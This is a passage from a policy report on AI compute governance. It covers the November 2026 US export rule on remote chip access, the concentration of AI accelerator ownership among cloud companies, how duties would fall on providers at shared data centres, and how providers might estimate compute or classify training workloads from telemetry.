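Data centres that were already selling a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the restricted countries must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rule does not define "significant volume", but several law firms think it probably means anything above 12 million TPP. A data centre that continues without a licence risks losing access to new American chips, the same penalty Heim and colleagues suggested for their own scheme.

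The National Law Review reports that BIS will review licence applications under the data-centre provision case by case. How much the rule restricts Chinese developers will therefore depend on how often officials approve large arrangements. BIS has had only a few weeks to use the rule, which is too little time to judge its effect.

The licence requirement does not apply to data centres that provide the restricted customers with computing power only for "commercial recommender systems". These rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the next video on a social network. Systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption avoids disrupting ordinary online businesses, but it is harder to check than the rest of the rule because recommender systems and chatbots can run on the same chips. The data centre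 would need some way to tell which one its customer was running.

Under a separate provision, BIS now requires a licence for chip shipments to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are especially likely to end up with buyers who are not allowed to have them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

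Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. It would still have to follow the rule on Chinese customers, which has no exception for American operators. Critics can fairly object that the exemption helps companies that already dominate the cloud market. BIS would probably answer that it can investigate and punish an American company more easily.

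### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS used to advise cloud companies that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the authority to impose every part of the rule.

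BIS's best argument is that it is still regulating chips. It has long been able to set conditions on how a buyer uses controlled hardware after export, and the rule treats serving a Chinese customer as one such use. This argument seems strongest when a supplier is about to ship new servers. It is weaker for a Malaysian company that imported its chips lawfully years ago and has merely signed a new customer. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from ordinary judicial review, so a company might have to wait until BIS tried to punish it before it could challenge BIS's authority in court.

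The rule is harder to defend in how it treats past exports. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Many companies took this to mean that they could not send chips to a Chinese buyer. BIS now maintains that the phrase has always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

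The older control can apply where the new one does not. A small data centre that rents 300 of its 400 H100s to a Chinese company is well below 12 million TPP but above the 50% limit. The two tests fit together well as policy, but it is legally difficult to tell companies that they have been violating a rule since 2023 when the agency's own published guidance suggested that cloud services were allowed.

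The chip industry has until January to file comments on the November rule. Lawyers who advise the industry have raised practical problems. A data centre has to keep a running total of the computing power available to every restricted customer across all its linked sites, but BIS has not settled how to calculate that total. It may also need information that its existing contracts do not entitle it to. These are real burdens, and they will affect far more data centres than the safety proposals would, because the rule's threshold is much lower, at about 1/66 of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110.

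Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun immediately called the rule economic coercion and said China would act to protect its interests, according to Global News. American officials may see this as a sign that the rule matters. It also shows the disadvantage of relying on data centres in other countries, whose governments may not want to choose between American chips and Chinese customers. If enough operators found another source of chips, BIS would lose its influence over them.

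### What the record means for AI safety

The November rule shows that a government can require compute providers to check their customers, even when the checks are complicated. BIS wrote a threshold that covers several sites at once, required checks on customers' owners and extended the duties to customers' customers. It made the rule binding within four days of announcing it. But this doesn't show that such checks improve safety, and the measures differ greatly in what officials would have learned from them about AI development.

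| Measure | Reports on training in the United States | Results of safety tests | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the September 2024 proposal | Yes, from developers | Yes, from developers | No |
| January 2024 proposal on cloud customers | Only when the customer is foreign | No | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | No | No | No |
| January 2026 rule on chip sales to China | No | No | Yes |
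| Remote Access Security Act | No | No | No, the bill has not passed |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | No | No | Yes |

The two measures in force concern who gets computing power, and neither requires a provider to report domestic training or ask for evidence of safety tests. The federal reporting measures that covered testing applied to developers. The Diffusion Rule's security standards might have protected model weights in foreign data centres, but they ended with the rest of that rule. Since then, the main binding safety reporting requirements in the United States have come from state laws that apply to developers, such as California's SB 53.

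The November rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, where American companies do most of their frontier training. The National Law Review notes that the rule's text excludes compute rented there because the chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Ohio without triggering the new data-centre licence, although sanctions or other export controls might still apply. The January 2024 proposal would have made the Ohio provider identify that customer. BIS currently has stricter customer checks for a data centre in Malaysia than for one in the United States.

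Extending the rule to American sites would not make it a safety rule. Its threshold is right for catching a foreign customer with a moderately large cluster but much too low for finding frontier projects. At a third of their peak 16-bit rate, the 758 H100s needed to reach the threshold would take more than a decade to perform 10^26 operations. The rule also uses aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, while a safety regulator would need to know how much the customer had used over the whole project.

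The purpose of the rule also affects how customers will behave. A Chinese developer that reveals its identity may lose access to chips, so it has a strong reason to hide. A domestic developer that reports a large training run can usually continue after filing some documents, so it has less to gain from lying. If the government used the same reports to decide whom to cut off, honest developers might become more reluctant to volunteer information to their providers. A safety scheme would therefore do better with its own rules on how officials may use the information, even if it borrowed the customer checks.

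Using cloud providers to oversee domestic AI training would also need a different legal basis, because export law gives BIS little authority over an American company that trains a model in the United States. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require reports, and a later president ended the requirement without needing Congress. Duties on cloud providers would last longer if Congress wrote them into a statute. The only bill on compute providers that the House passed in 2026 was about foreign customers.

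## How much AI computing the large cloud companies control

Rules on cloud companies reach AI developers only if the developers use those companies' machines. Market share is one way to find out whether they do, but it can mean three different things: a company's share of business spending on cloud services, of the world's AI accelerators, or of frontier training runs. The chokepoint proposal depends most on the share of training runs, for which there is far less public data than for the other two.

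### Cloud revenue

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimate that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon received 26% of this, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%. Oracle and Alibaba had about 4% each, SpaceX (which owns SpaceXAI) had 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic had 2% each.

The combined market share of the three largest cloud companies rose only slightly, from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% in the same quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Over the past year, Amazon's share fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three.

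The market Synergy measures includes rented computers, the software platforms that run on them, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. AI services make up only about a third of it, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A company could therefore earn a large share of the revenue from file storage and databases but host very little AI training.

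Cloud revenue also leaves out the computing that a company does for itself. Meta has no cloud business and so no share of this revenue, but by Epoch AI's estimates it owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025. CoreWeave and Anthropic have equal shares of cloud revenue, but CoreWeave owned the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s and Anthropic owned almost none. Anthropic is in the ranking because it sells businesses access to its models, which run on rented chips. Among the three largest clouds, Amazon has the most revenue, but Google owns the most AI compute.

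### Ownership of AI accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Excluding Meta, which does not rent out its chips, the share was about 60%.

To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit rate by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. By this measure, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Peak rates are only a rough guide to how much useful work a chip does.

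Epoch AI estimates chip ownership mainly from sales. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, regularly tells investors that roughly half of its data centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, checks the results against each company's capital spending, and allows for the 5 to 10% discount that the largest buyers seem to get. It also credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design themselves. Those chips account for most of the difference between the five companies' share of Nvidia compute, about 60%, and their overall share of 71%.

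The split between companies is the weakest part of the estimate, because most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025 and Epoch AI had to extend them. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI gave a lower figure of about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The rise looks more certain than the exact level. About a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot fully break down, including dozens of specialist AI clouds and companies building data centres with support from their national governments. Smugglers may have taken another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China in 2024 and 2025.

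The figures are also almost a year old, and the trend may have reversed since. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said its sales growth came mainly from customers outside the top five, whose share fell to slightly over half of data centre revenue. One quarter of one company's sales is weak evidence, particularly as Google and Amazon were making more of their own chips at the time.

Even if the 71% figure is right, the remaining 29% comes to about 5.8 million H100 equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI was using for all purposes at the end of 2025. Those chips have many owners, and a developer could not simply rent them all. Still, a government that regulated only the five largest owners would leave out far more compute than any one developer uses.

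### Frontier training

Estimates of how much compute each developer uses are the best available substitute for a count of training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

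These add up to about 6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly everything, account for 48% of that, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mostly use their own companies' chips, account for the rest. So outside companies owned only about half of the compute that the five developers used. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and the outside share could easily be 40% or close to 60%.

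Epoch AI has better evidence for OpenAI's computing capacity than for Anthropic's. OpenAI reported that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives almost the same amount of compute. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that its competitor had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or the memo may be wrong.

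The estimates cover research and inference as well as training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and R&D, and Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer might therefore do its largest training run at a single site whose owner supplies only a small part of the developer's total compute.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, freely available models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks. A hyperscaler's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor guide to its share of frontier training.

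### Who hosts the main developers

The table covers ten companies that train large general-purpose models. It includes Microsoft and Amazon because both have their own AI laboratories, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes these as much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. The evidence for Alibaba comes from Globaia, which reproduces Epoch AI's data on individual sites. Developers rarely disclose where a particular training run took place, so the table lists the companies that own the compute each developer uses.

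| Developer | Who owns the compute it uses | Is the owner independent of the developer? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; newer contracts with Google and Amazon | Separate companies, but Microsoft holds shares in it | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Mainly Amazon and Google; SpaceXAI and CoreWeave since 2026 | Separate companies, but Amazon and Google hold shares in it | Epoch AI |
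| Google | Mostly Google | No | Epoch AI |
| Meta | Mostly Meta; some rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Only for the rented part | Epoch AI |
| SpaceXAI | Mostly SpaceXAI, with outside investors in Colossus 2 | No | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | Presumably mostly Microsoft | No | Epoch AI |
| Amazon | Presumably mostly Amazon | No | Epoch AI |
| Alibaba | Alibaba, at its Zhangbei site | No | Globaia |
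| Mistral | Unclear | Unclear | Epoch AI's user estimates omit it |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Epoch AI's user estimates omit it |

A rule is counted here as reaching a developer if it binds a company that owns at least some of the developer's compute. Rules on Amazon, Microsoft and Google would then reach six of the ten developers: those three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (through its contract with Google). Rules on the five largest owners would also cover Meta's and Oracle's own data centres, but would reach the same six developers.

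A government could instead cover every owner of more than 500,000 H100 equivalents. This would add CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, which had about 550,000 at the end of 2025, and bring the total to seven owners. Together they had about 78% of the world's AI compute.

The number of arm's-length customers is smaller and depends on how strict the test is. In the table below, a developer passes the loose test if it rents from another company. It passes the strict test if that company also has no known shares in the developer and does not train competing models.

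| Owners the rules cover | Developers reached, of ten | Renting from another covered company | Renting from a covered company with no shares in them and no competing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 6 | 3: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | 0 |
| The same, plus Meta and Oracle | 6 | 3: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | 2: OpenAI and Meta, from Oracle |
| Every owner above 500,000 H100 equivalents | 7 | 3: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | 3: OpenAI and Meta, from Oracle and CoreWeave; Anthropic, from CoreWeave |

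Google also rents capacity from SpaceXAI, but this capacity is not counted because Google may be using it for cloud customers rather than to train its own models. Mistral and DeepSeek could raise each total by up to two. Alibaba probably falls below 500,000, since Epoch AI's central estimate of all the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers bought officially is only 400,000. However, Alibaba may also have many Huawei chips.

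The narrowest version of the proposal would apply only to the three largest clouds. It would reach OpenAI and Anthropic, but both also use very large sites that belong to other companies, so counting the developers it reaches overstates its coverage. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, an Oracle project, had about 510,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, has about 300,000. The rules would not cover a training run at either site, so leaving out Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI would be a serious mistake for a safety regulator.

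The threshold of 500,000 H100 equivalents is convenient because Epoch AI can name the owners above it. A threshold of 50,000 would be roughly the size of a single cluster that developers had to report under Executive Order 14110. The rules would then also cover the car maker Tesla, which said it had 120,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025, and an unknown number of specialist clouds. Covering these additional owners would be easier to justify if any of them hosted frontier training, but the public data does not show which of them do.

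### How the market has changed since 2024

In 2023, a few cloud providers supplied most of the compute that frontier developers rented. It now takes more providers to account for most of it. CoreWeave had 53,000 chips at the end of 2023, 250,000 a year later and about half a million by the end of 2025. It has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined. Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack and Nscale are also among the fastest-growing cloud companies, according to TelecomTV.

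Oracle grew even faster in absolute terms. Its capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Most of that bought computing equipment, because Oracle leases its data centres rather than buying them. Oracle passes the strict test in the table, but it would have a lot to lose from a dispute with OpenAI, its largest cloud customer.

Developers have also spread their business across more providers. OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic added CoreWeave and then SpaceXAI, which it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Each new provider makes a developer less dependent on its shareholders' data centres, but leaves no single provider with a full record of what the developer does.

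Some hyperscalers have also become customers of other cloud companies. Starting in late 2025, Meta signed large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents compute from specialist clouds and rents it to its own customers. SpaceXAI has become a supplier, and now rents capacity to Google as well as Anthropic.

There is less evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are about to own their compute. Both reportedly want to invest in their own, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. They can also pay for more than they used to. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, says the AI laboratories "are becoming hyperscalers".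 But in September 2026 Epoch AI still described virtually all of the two companies' compute as owned by their cloud partners.

Amazon built its New Carlisle data centre to order for Anthropic. The site had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is the only user or nearly so. Amazon owns and runs the machines, so rules on cloud providers would cover the site.

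Google's sales of its TPU chips could make ownership harder to track. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google now supplies TPUs to other companies' sites and to customers' own data centres, with supply deals through Oracle and Crux AI. Until recently, the total number of TPUs was roughly the number Google owned. If Anthropic buys TPUs and puts them in a building it leases, Google may have no control over them, even though it designed them.

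### Who the provider is when several companies share a site

A law that puts duties on "the provider" has to specify which company that is when different companies own the building and the chips, as in a colocation data centre. A third company may run the chips, and a fourth may resell access to them.

Suppose an investment fund owns a building in Texas. A specialist AI cloud owns and runs 60,000 chips inside it, and Microsoft rents all of them and resells the capacity to a developer. The fund knows how much electricity the building uses. The specialist knows which chips are busy and for how long, but it may know only that its customer is Microsoft. Microsoft knows who the developer is and what it pays, but may not have the detailed technical records. The specialist and Microsoft could both stop the work quickly, but the fund could stop it only by cutting the power or locking the tenants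 out.

Heim and colleagues' definition, a firm that owns or operates data centres and supplies compute, clearly covers the specialist. It would also cover Microsoft, which operates data centres elsewhere, but perhaps not a small reseller that owns no data centres. The fund would probably be exempt because it supplies a building, not compute. If the law required only one report, the specialist and Microsoft could each claim that the other was responsible for it. If the law required both to report, the regulator would receive two reports on one training run and might count it twice.

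A more workable rule would divide the duties by what each company does:

- The company that signs the contract with the developer checks the developer's identity and receives proof that it has notified the government.
- The company that runs the machines keeps the usage records and gives the job a reference number that both companies use.
- Whichever company controls the developer's access carries out an order to suspend it.
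- The chip owner is responsible for any duty that the contracts do not assign to someone else.

The chip owner is a sensible default because a regulator can find it through sales records even when the customer contracts are secret. The landlord would need to do little more than name its tenants. The November 2026 export rule already makes data centres consider their customers' customers, so asking a specialist cloud who is behind Microsoft's order would not be entirely new, but it would reveal Microsoft's customers to a competitor.

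Legal ownership is a less useful test of who controls chips when outside investors own part of a data centre. SpaceXAI shares ownership of Colossus 2 with such investors, and Meta will do the same at Hyperion, its large site under construction. Companies often arrange this through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to hold one project. Such a vehicle may have no engineers and no contact with the people using the chips. If a law counted chips by legal owner, a company could also divide a million chips among several vehicles to keep each below the law's threshold. Epoch AI avoids this by informally crediting chips to the technology company that controls them. A statute would need a formal rule for doing so, such as adding together all the chips whose use one company controls.

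Cloud companies also run inference themselves when a business uses Anthropic's models through Amazon or OpenAI's through Microsoft. The developer may then be unable to move those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that such use made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and that the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models was at most about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. A rule about deployed models would have to treat the cloud company as an operator of the model as well as a supplier of chips.

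### Concentrated ownership without independent hosts

Supporters of the cloud proposal can fairly claim that the market is concentrated enough for it. Seven companies own almost four-fifths of the world's AI compute, and together they supply at least part of the compute that seven of the ten developers use. CoreWeave and SpaceXAI have made the list longer, but officials could still keep track of it.

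The same seven companies are much less well placed to report independently on AI developers. Five of them train their own large models, and for that work they would be reporting on themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic use outside hosts, but those hosts include shareholders and direct competitors. Of the large owners, only Oracle and CoreWeave pass the strict test, and neither hosts all of any frontier developer's work.

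The evidence since 2024 is mixed on whether independent hosts are disappearing. Meta used to rely almost entirely on its own chips but now rents some. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their compute, had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's illustration, if they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years. Outside hosts would then matter more, unless the two companies bought their own chips.

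Current construction plans do not clearly show whether AI developers will rent data centres or own them. Of the five largest sites by planned size in Epoch AI's list, New Carlisle and OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico, which total 3,675 megawatts, are for developers that rent. Hyperion and Colossus 2, which total 3,163 megawatts, belong at least partly to companies that train their own models. The largest site, Microsoft's 2,263-megawatt project in Wisconsin, could serve Microsoft or its customers. Epoch AI's coverage is incomplete and includes only projects that have started construction, so these figures would not include sites that developers later decide to build for themselves.

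Present evidence better supports the claim that ownership of AI computing is concentrated than the claim that the owners are independent of the developers. Rules on a handful of owners could reach most of the best-known developers, but would produce independent reports on only two or three of them. This may be enough if a government mainly wants secure data centres, because Google can protect a building whether or not it owns the model inside. The lack of independence is a much bigger problem if the government wants someone to contradict a developer's false report.

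Companies already have most of the missing facts on file. The most useful addition would be a list of training runs above 10^26 operations, with the site, chip owner, operator and seller for each. Governments that already require notices about such runs could add those four details to the form. A regulator could then calculate the share of frontier training done on an outside company's machines, instead of guessing from how many chips each developer rents.

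A register of chip owners would cover the part of the market that Epoch AI cannot break down. It would have to record who controls the chips as well as who legally owns them, and owners would need to update it when they sold or moved a large number. Satellite images could not replace a register because, as Epoch AI notes, they may not reveal who owns or uses the chips.

Finally, regulators would need to read the contracts. A host's ability to act independently depends on whether it may inspect the site's records and suspend the tenant, how much of its revenue comes from that tenant, and what it would owe if it stopped the work. Very little of this is public. Even Nvidia's annual report does not name a company that contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by buying services from its cloud customers, and describes it only as an "AI research and deployment company". Epoch AI thinks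 it is very likely OpenAI.

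## What a provider can see of its customers' work

A provider whose contract lets it inspect a customer's site can still find only what its records contain, and nobody designed those records for safety regulation. Heim and colleagues sort the information into five layers, from the customer's identity to its code and data. A regulator would learn the most from the layers closest to the work itself, but providers have the least access to them.

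| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, addresses, card details, internet addresses, type of device | Yes | Who claims to be renting the chips |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between servers | Usually | Whether the chips are busy, and which of them are working together |
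| Chip-level data | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | What kind of job is probably running |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, model settings | No | Most of what a safety rule might ask about |

Billing records are the hardest records for a customer to falsify. A customer that gives a false name and address still cannot use 40,000 chips while paying for 400.

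Power readings show how heavily a site's computers are being used. One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), so a steady load of 21 megawatts suggests that roughly 90 to 110 such racks are running. Governments have begun to collect such figures for other reasons. European rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their installed power, energy use and data traffic. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing chip imports with power use could show whether the chips were running where their owner said they were, but not who was using them.

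Network records add something that power readings cannot. If thousands of servers constantly exchange data, they are probably working on the same job.

Chip-level readings come from counters built into the hardware and can show, for example, how precise the numbers in a calculation are. This helps to distinguish AI jobs, which often use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, from scientific simulations, which usually need more precision. But providers have difficulty collecting these readings from "bare metal" machines, on which the customer installs all the software itself. A frontier developer that wants full control of its machines may well rent them this way. The provider would still run the network and could measure the power, but it would know less about the developer, its largest customer, than about many small customers.

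Providers do not normally look at customers' code and data, except when repairing the service or when the law compels them. Training constantly changes a model's weights, whereas ordinary inference does not, so a provider that could see whether a job was rewriting the weights in its memory would have especially useful, direct evidence of training. Heim and colleagues say providers cannot currently observe whether weights are being rewritten.

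### Compute accounting

The simplest way to estimate a customer's operations from these records is to multiply four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 chip's peak speed is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Utilisation here means the share of that peak the chip actually reaches. At 34% utilisation, the figure Heim and colleagues use, one chip would perform about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a developer would need about 38,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations in that time.

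Heim and colleagues put the figure at around 60,000 H100s for the same utilisation and the same 90 days. They do not state the peak speed they assumed, but their answer implies about 630 trillion operations a second per chip, well below the usual 16-bit figure. A slower version of the H100, made for standard server slots, peaks at about 756 trillion and would still give only about 50,000 chips. Heim and colleagues may have allowed for idle time, since 60,000 of the faster version would be right if the chips ran for only 57 of the 90 days, but the paper does not mention this.

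The difference would matter if a government used the number to decide which customers a provider had to watch. A provider that watched only customers with at least 60,000 H100s would miss one with 45,000, even though that customer could reach 10^26 operations in less than 80 days.

The lower figure is also unsafe as a cut-off, because 26,000 chips would be enough at 50% utilisation. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, would need about 19,000 chips at 34% utilisation. At the full 8-bit peak, which real jobs do not reach, it would need about 6,500. A cautious regulator could tell providers to start checking customers at around 6,500 chips and to measure utilisation for those above that size.

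The November 2026 export rule applies at roughly 750 H100s, which would take about twelve and a half years to perform 10^26 operations at 34% utilisation. The rule does not depend on utilisation, so a data centre can mostly apply it from billing records once it knows who its customers are. Applying a threshold on training operations also requires knowing how long the chips were used and their utilisation, and billing records do not include utilisation.

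Providers can either assume a chip's utilisation, which Heim and colleagues call a theoretical estimate, or measure it, which they call an empirical estimate. The best evidence for an empirical estimate is a counter on the chip that records the calculations the chip performs. If the provider cannot read that counter, it can estimate utilisation from the data moving in and out of the chip's memory or from the chip's power use.

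Measured utilisation can mislead because the word can mean either the share of time a chip is busy, which monitoring software often reports, or how close the chip comes to its peak speed. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* says that utilisation in training often approaches 80%, presumably meaning busy time. A chip can be busy 80% of the time and still perform only 34% of its possible operations, because it spends much of that time moving data. In that case, a provider that put 80% into the formula would overstate the customer's total by a factor of about 2.4.

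Power draw is an even rougher guide to the amount of computation. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes tests in which a server with H100s peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18% below the manufacturer's rating. Changing the number of training examples the chips processed at once significantly changed the power draw. A provider would have to calibrate power readings for its own machines before using them to estimate the number of operations.

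No major provider publishes exactly how it measures usage for billing, so a regulator would have to agree a common method before comparing figures from different companies. These problems can easily change an estimate by a factor of two, which is tolerable for a developer at ten times the threshold but not for one close to it. Even an exact total would not show whether the customer had trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones or answered questions from chatbot users.

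### Telling training from inference

A provider would need workload classification to find out what a customer's chips were doing. This is possible in principle because training and inference produce different patterns of chip use over time.

In each step of training, the model makes predictions from a batch of examples, and the chips calculate how to change its weights to improve those predictions. This calculation takes about twice as many operations as making the predictions. The chips then combine their results, update the weights and start again. In a large run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle together for weeks. Inference activity rises and falls with the number of requests users send.

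The difference in power use between training and inference is large enough to affect how companies design data centres. If servers rarely reach peak power at the same moment, an operator can install more of them on the same electricity supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites research in cloud data centres that found about 21% headroom for this with inference but only 3% with training, because chips in training reach their peaks together.

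Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to have four visible signs: tens of thousands of chips, a fairly constant workload, regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic with the outside world. They warn that these signs will change as hardware and training methods do. Reinforcement learning is already changing them. The model often generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so a training run can contain a lot of work that looks like inference.

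A provider could write simple rules based on these signs, or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise each kind of job. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 result from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing system, where classifiers distinguished AI jobs across ten model architectures, or basic designs, with 95% accuracy. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released similar data for other researchers. The dataset covered 3,430 labelled jobs and 26 architectures, and the challenge used about a minute of chip readings from each job.

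This is good evidence that ordinary chip readings contain a lot of information about a job. But the labels in the Supercloud data are names of architectures, while a regulator wants to know whether a job is training and how large it is. Heim and colleagues also doubt that such results would carry over to commercial clusters. Researchers produced most of the labelled examples by running the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups and sizes, and their software and data were probably more uniform than those of a cloud company's customers.

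### Newer tests on small machines

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) came closer to the regulator's question by building a classifier to decide whether a chip is being used for training. Their paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cites earlier work, including a 2025 study by Weakley and colleagues, showing that AI jobs can be told apart from other computing when nobody disguises them. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine measurements every second throughout each job, including power, temperature and memory use. The software that supplies these measurements comes with the chips and does not slow them down.

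In the baseline test, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. When the classifier was trained on one model of data-centre chip and tested on another, its accuracy fell but stayed above 90%. It made no mistakes on new, undisguised jobs when its training data included examples from the same model of chip. These results support Heim and colleagues' recommendation that providers collect labelled examples on their own hardware.

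Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe to measure the electric current going into a single Nvidia H200 chip. Using 930 five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. The probe could be useful when the company under inspection owns the chips, because the company could alter readings from its own software, but an inspector could attach a probe and take independent ones. A regulator might want this at Google, where no outside host can report on Gemini's training.

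Gargiulo tested one chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight data-centre chips. A run that reaches 10^26 operations in 90 days would use about 38,000 chips. Larger clusters might be easier to classify, because the provider can also look at traffic between thousands of servers, but these tests cannot confirm that. Rahman and Tajdari also do not list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training jobs, so their accuracy may not hold for this kind of training, which frontier developers now use heavily.

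*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power draw of a whole data centre behind one electricity meter. It compares a data centre running one dominant training run plus many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs with the same data centre when inference replaces the dominant run. The power draw of the smaller training jobs rises and falls at rates in the same range as the large run's, so they can be mistaken for it. This is mainly a problem for an outside inspector who has only the meter, because a provider can read each server separately.

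None of these classifiers would reveal that a developer had declared several small training runs but was using nearly all its chips for a single large one, because the correct label is "training" in both cases. To tell them apart, the provider would have to find out which chips were sharing results, and the best evidence for that is the traffic between servers. Heim and colleagues expect this traffic to be informative, but the accuracy figures from the MIT, Rahman and Gargiulo data do not measure how informative it is.

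A classifier that recognises only training would not help a data centre apply the export rule's exemption for recommender systems, because ranking videos and running a chatbot can both be inference.

Any classifier is also less reliable if the customer disguises its work. Disguising a job usually makes it less efficient, which is expensive when the job costs tens of millions of dollars, but a customer with enough to gain might pay the extra. Providers would have to keep testing their methods against people trying to defeat them.

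### Why a 5% error rate can be too high

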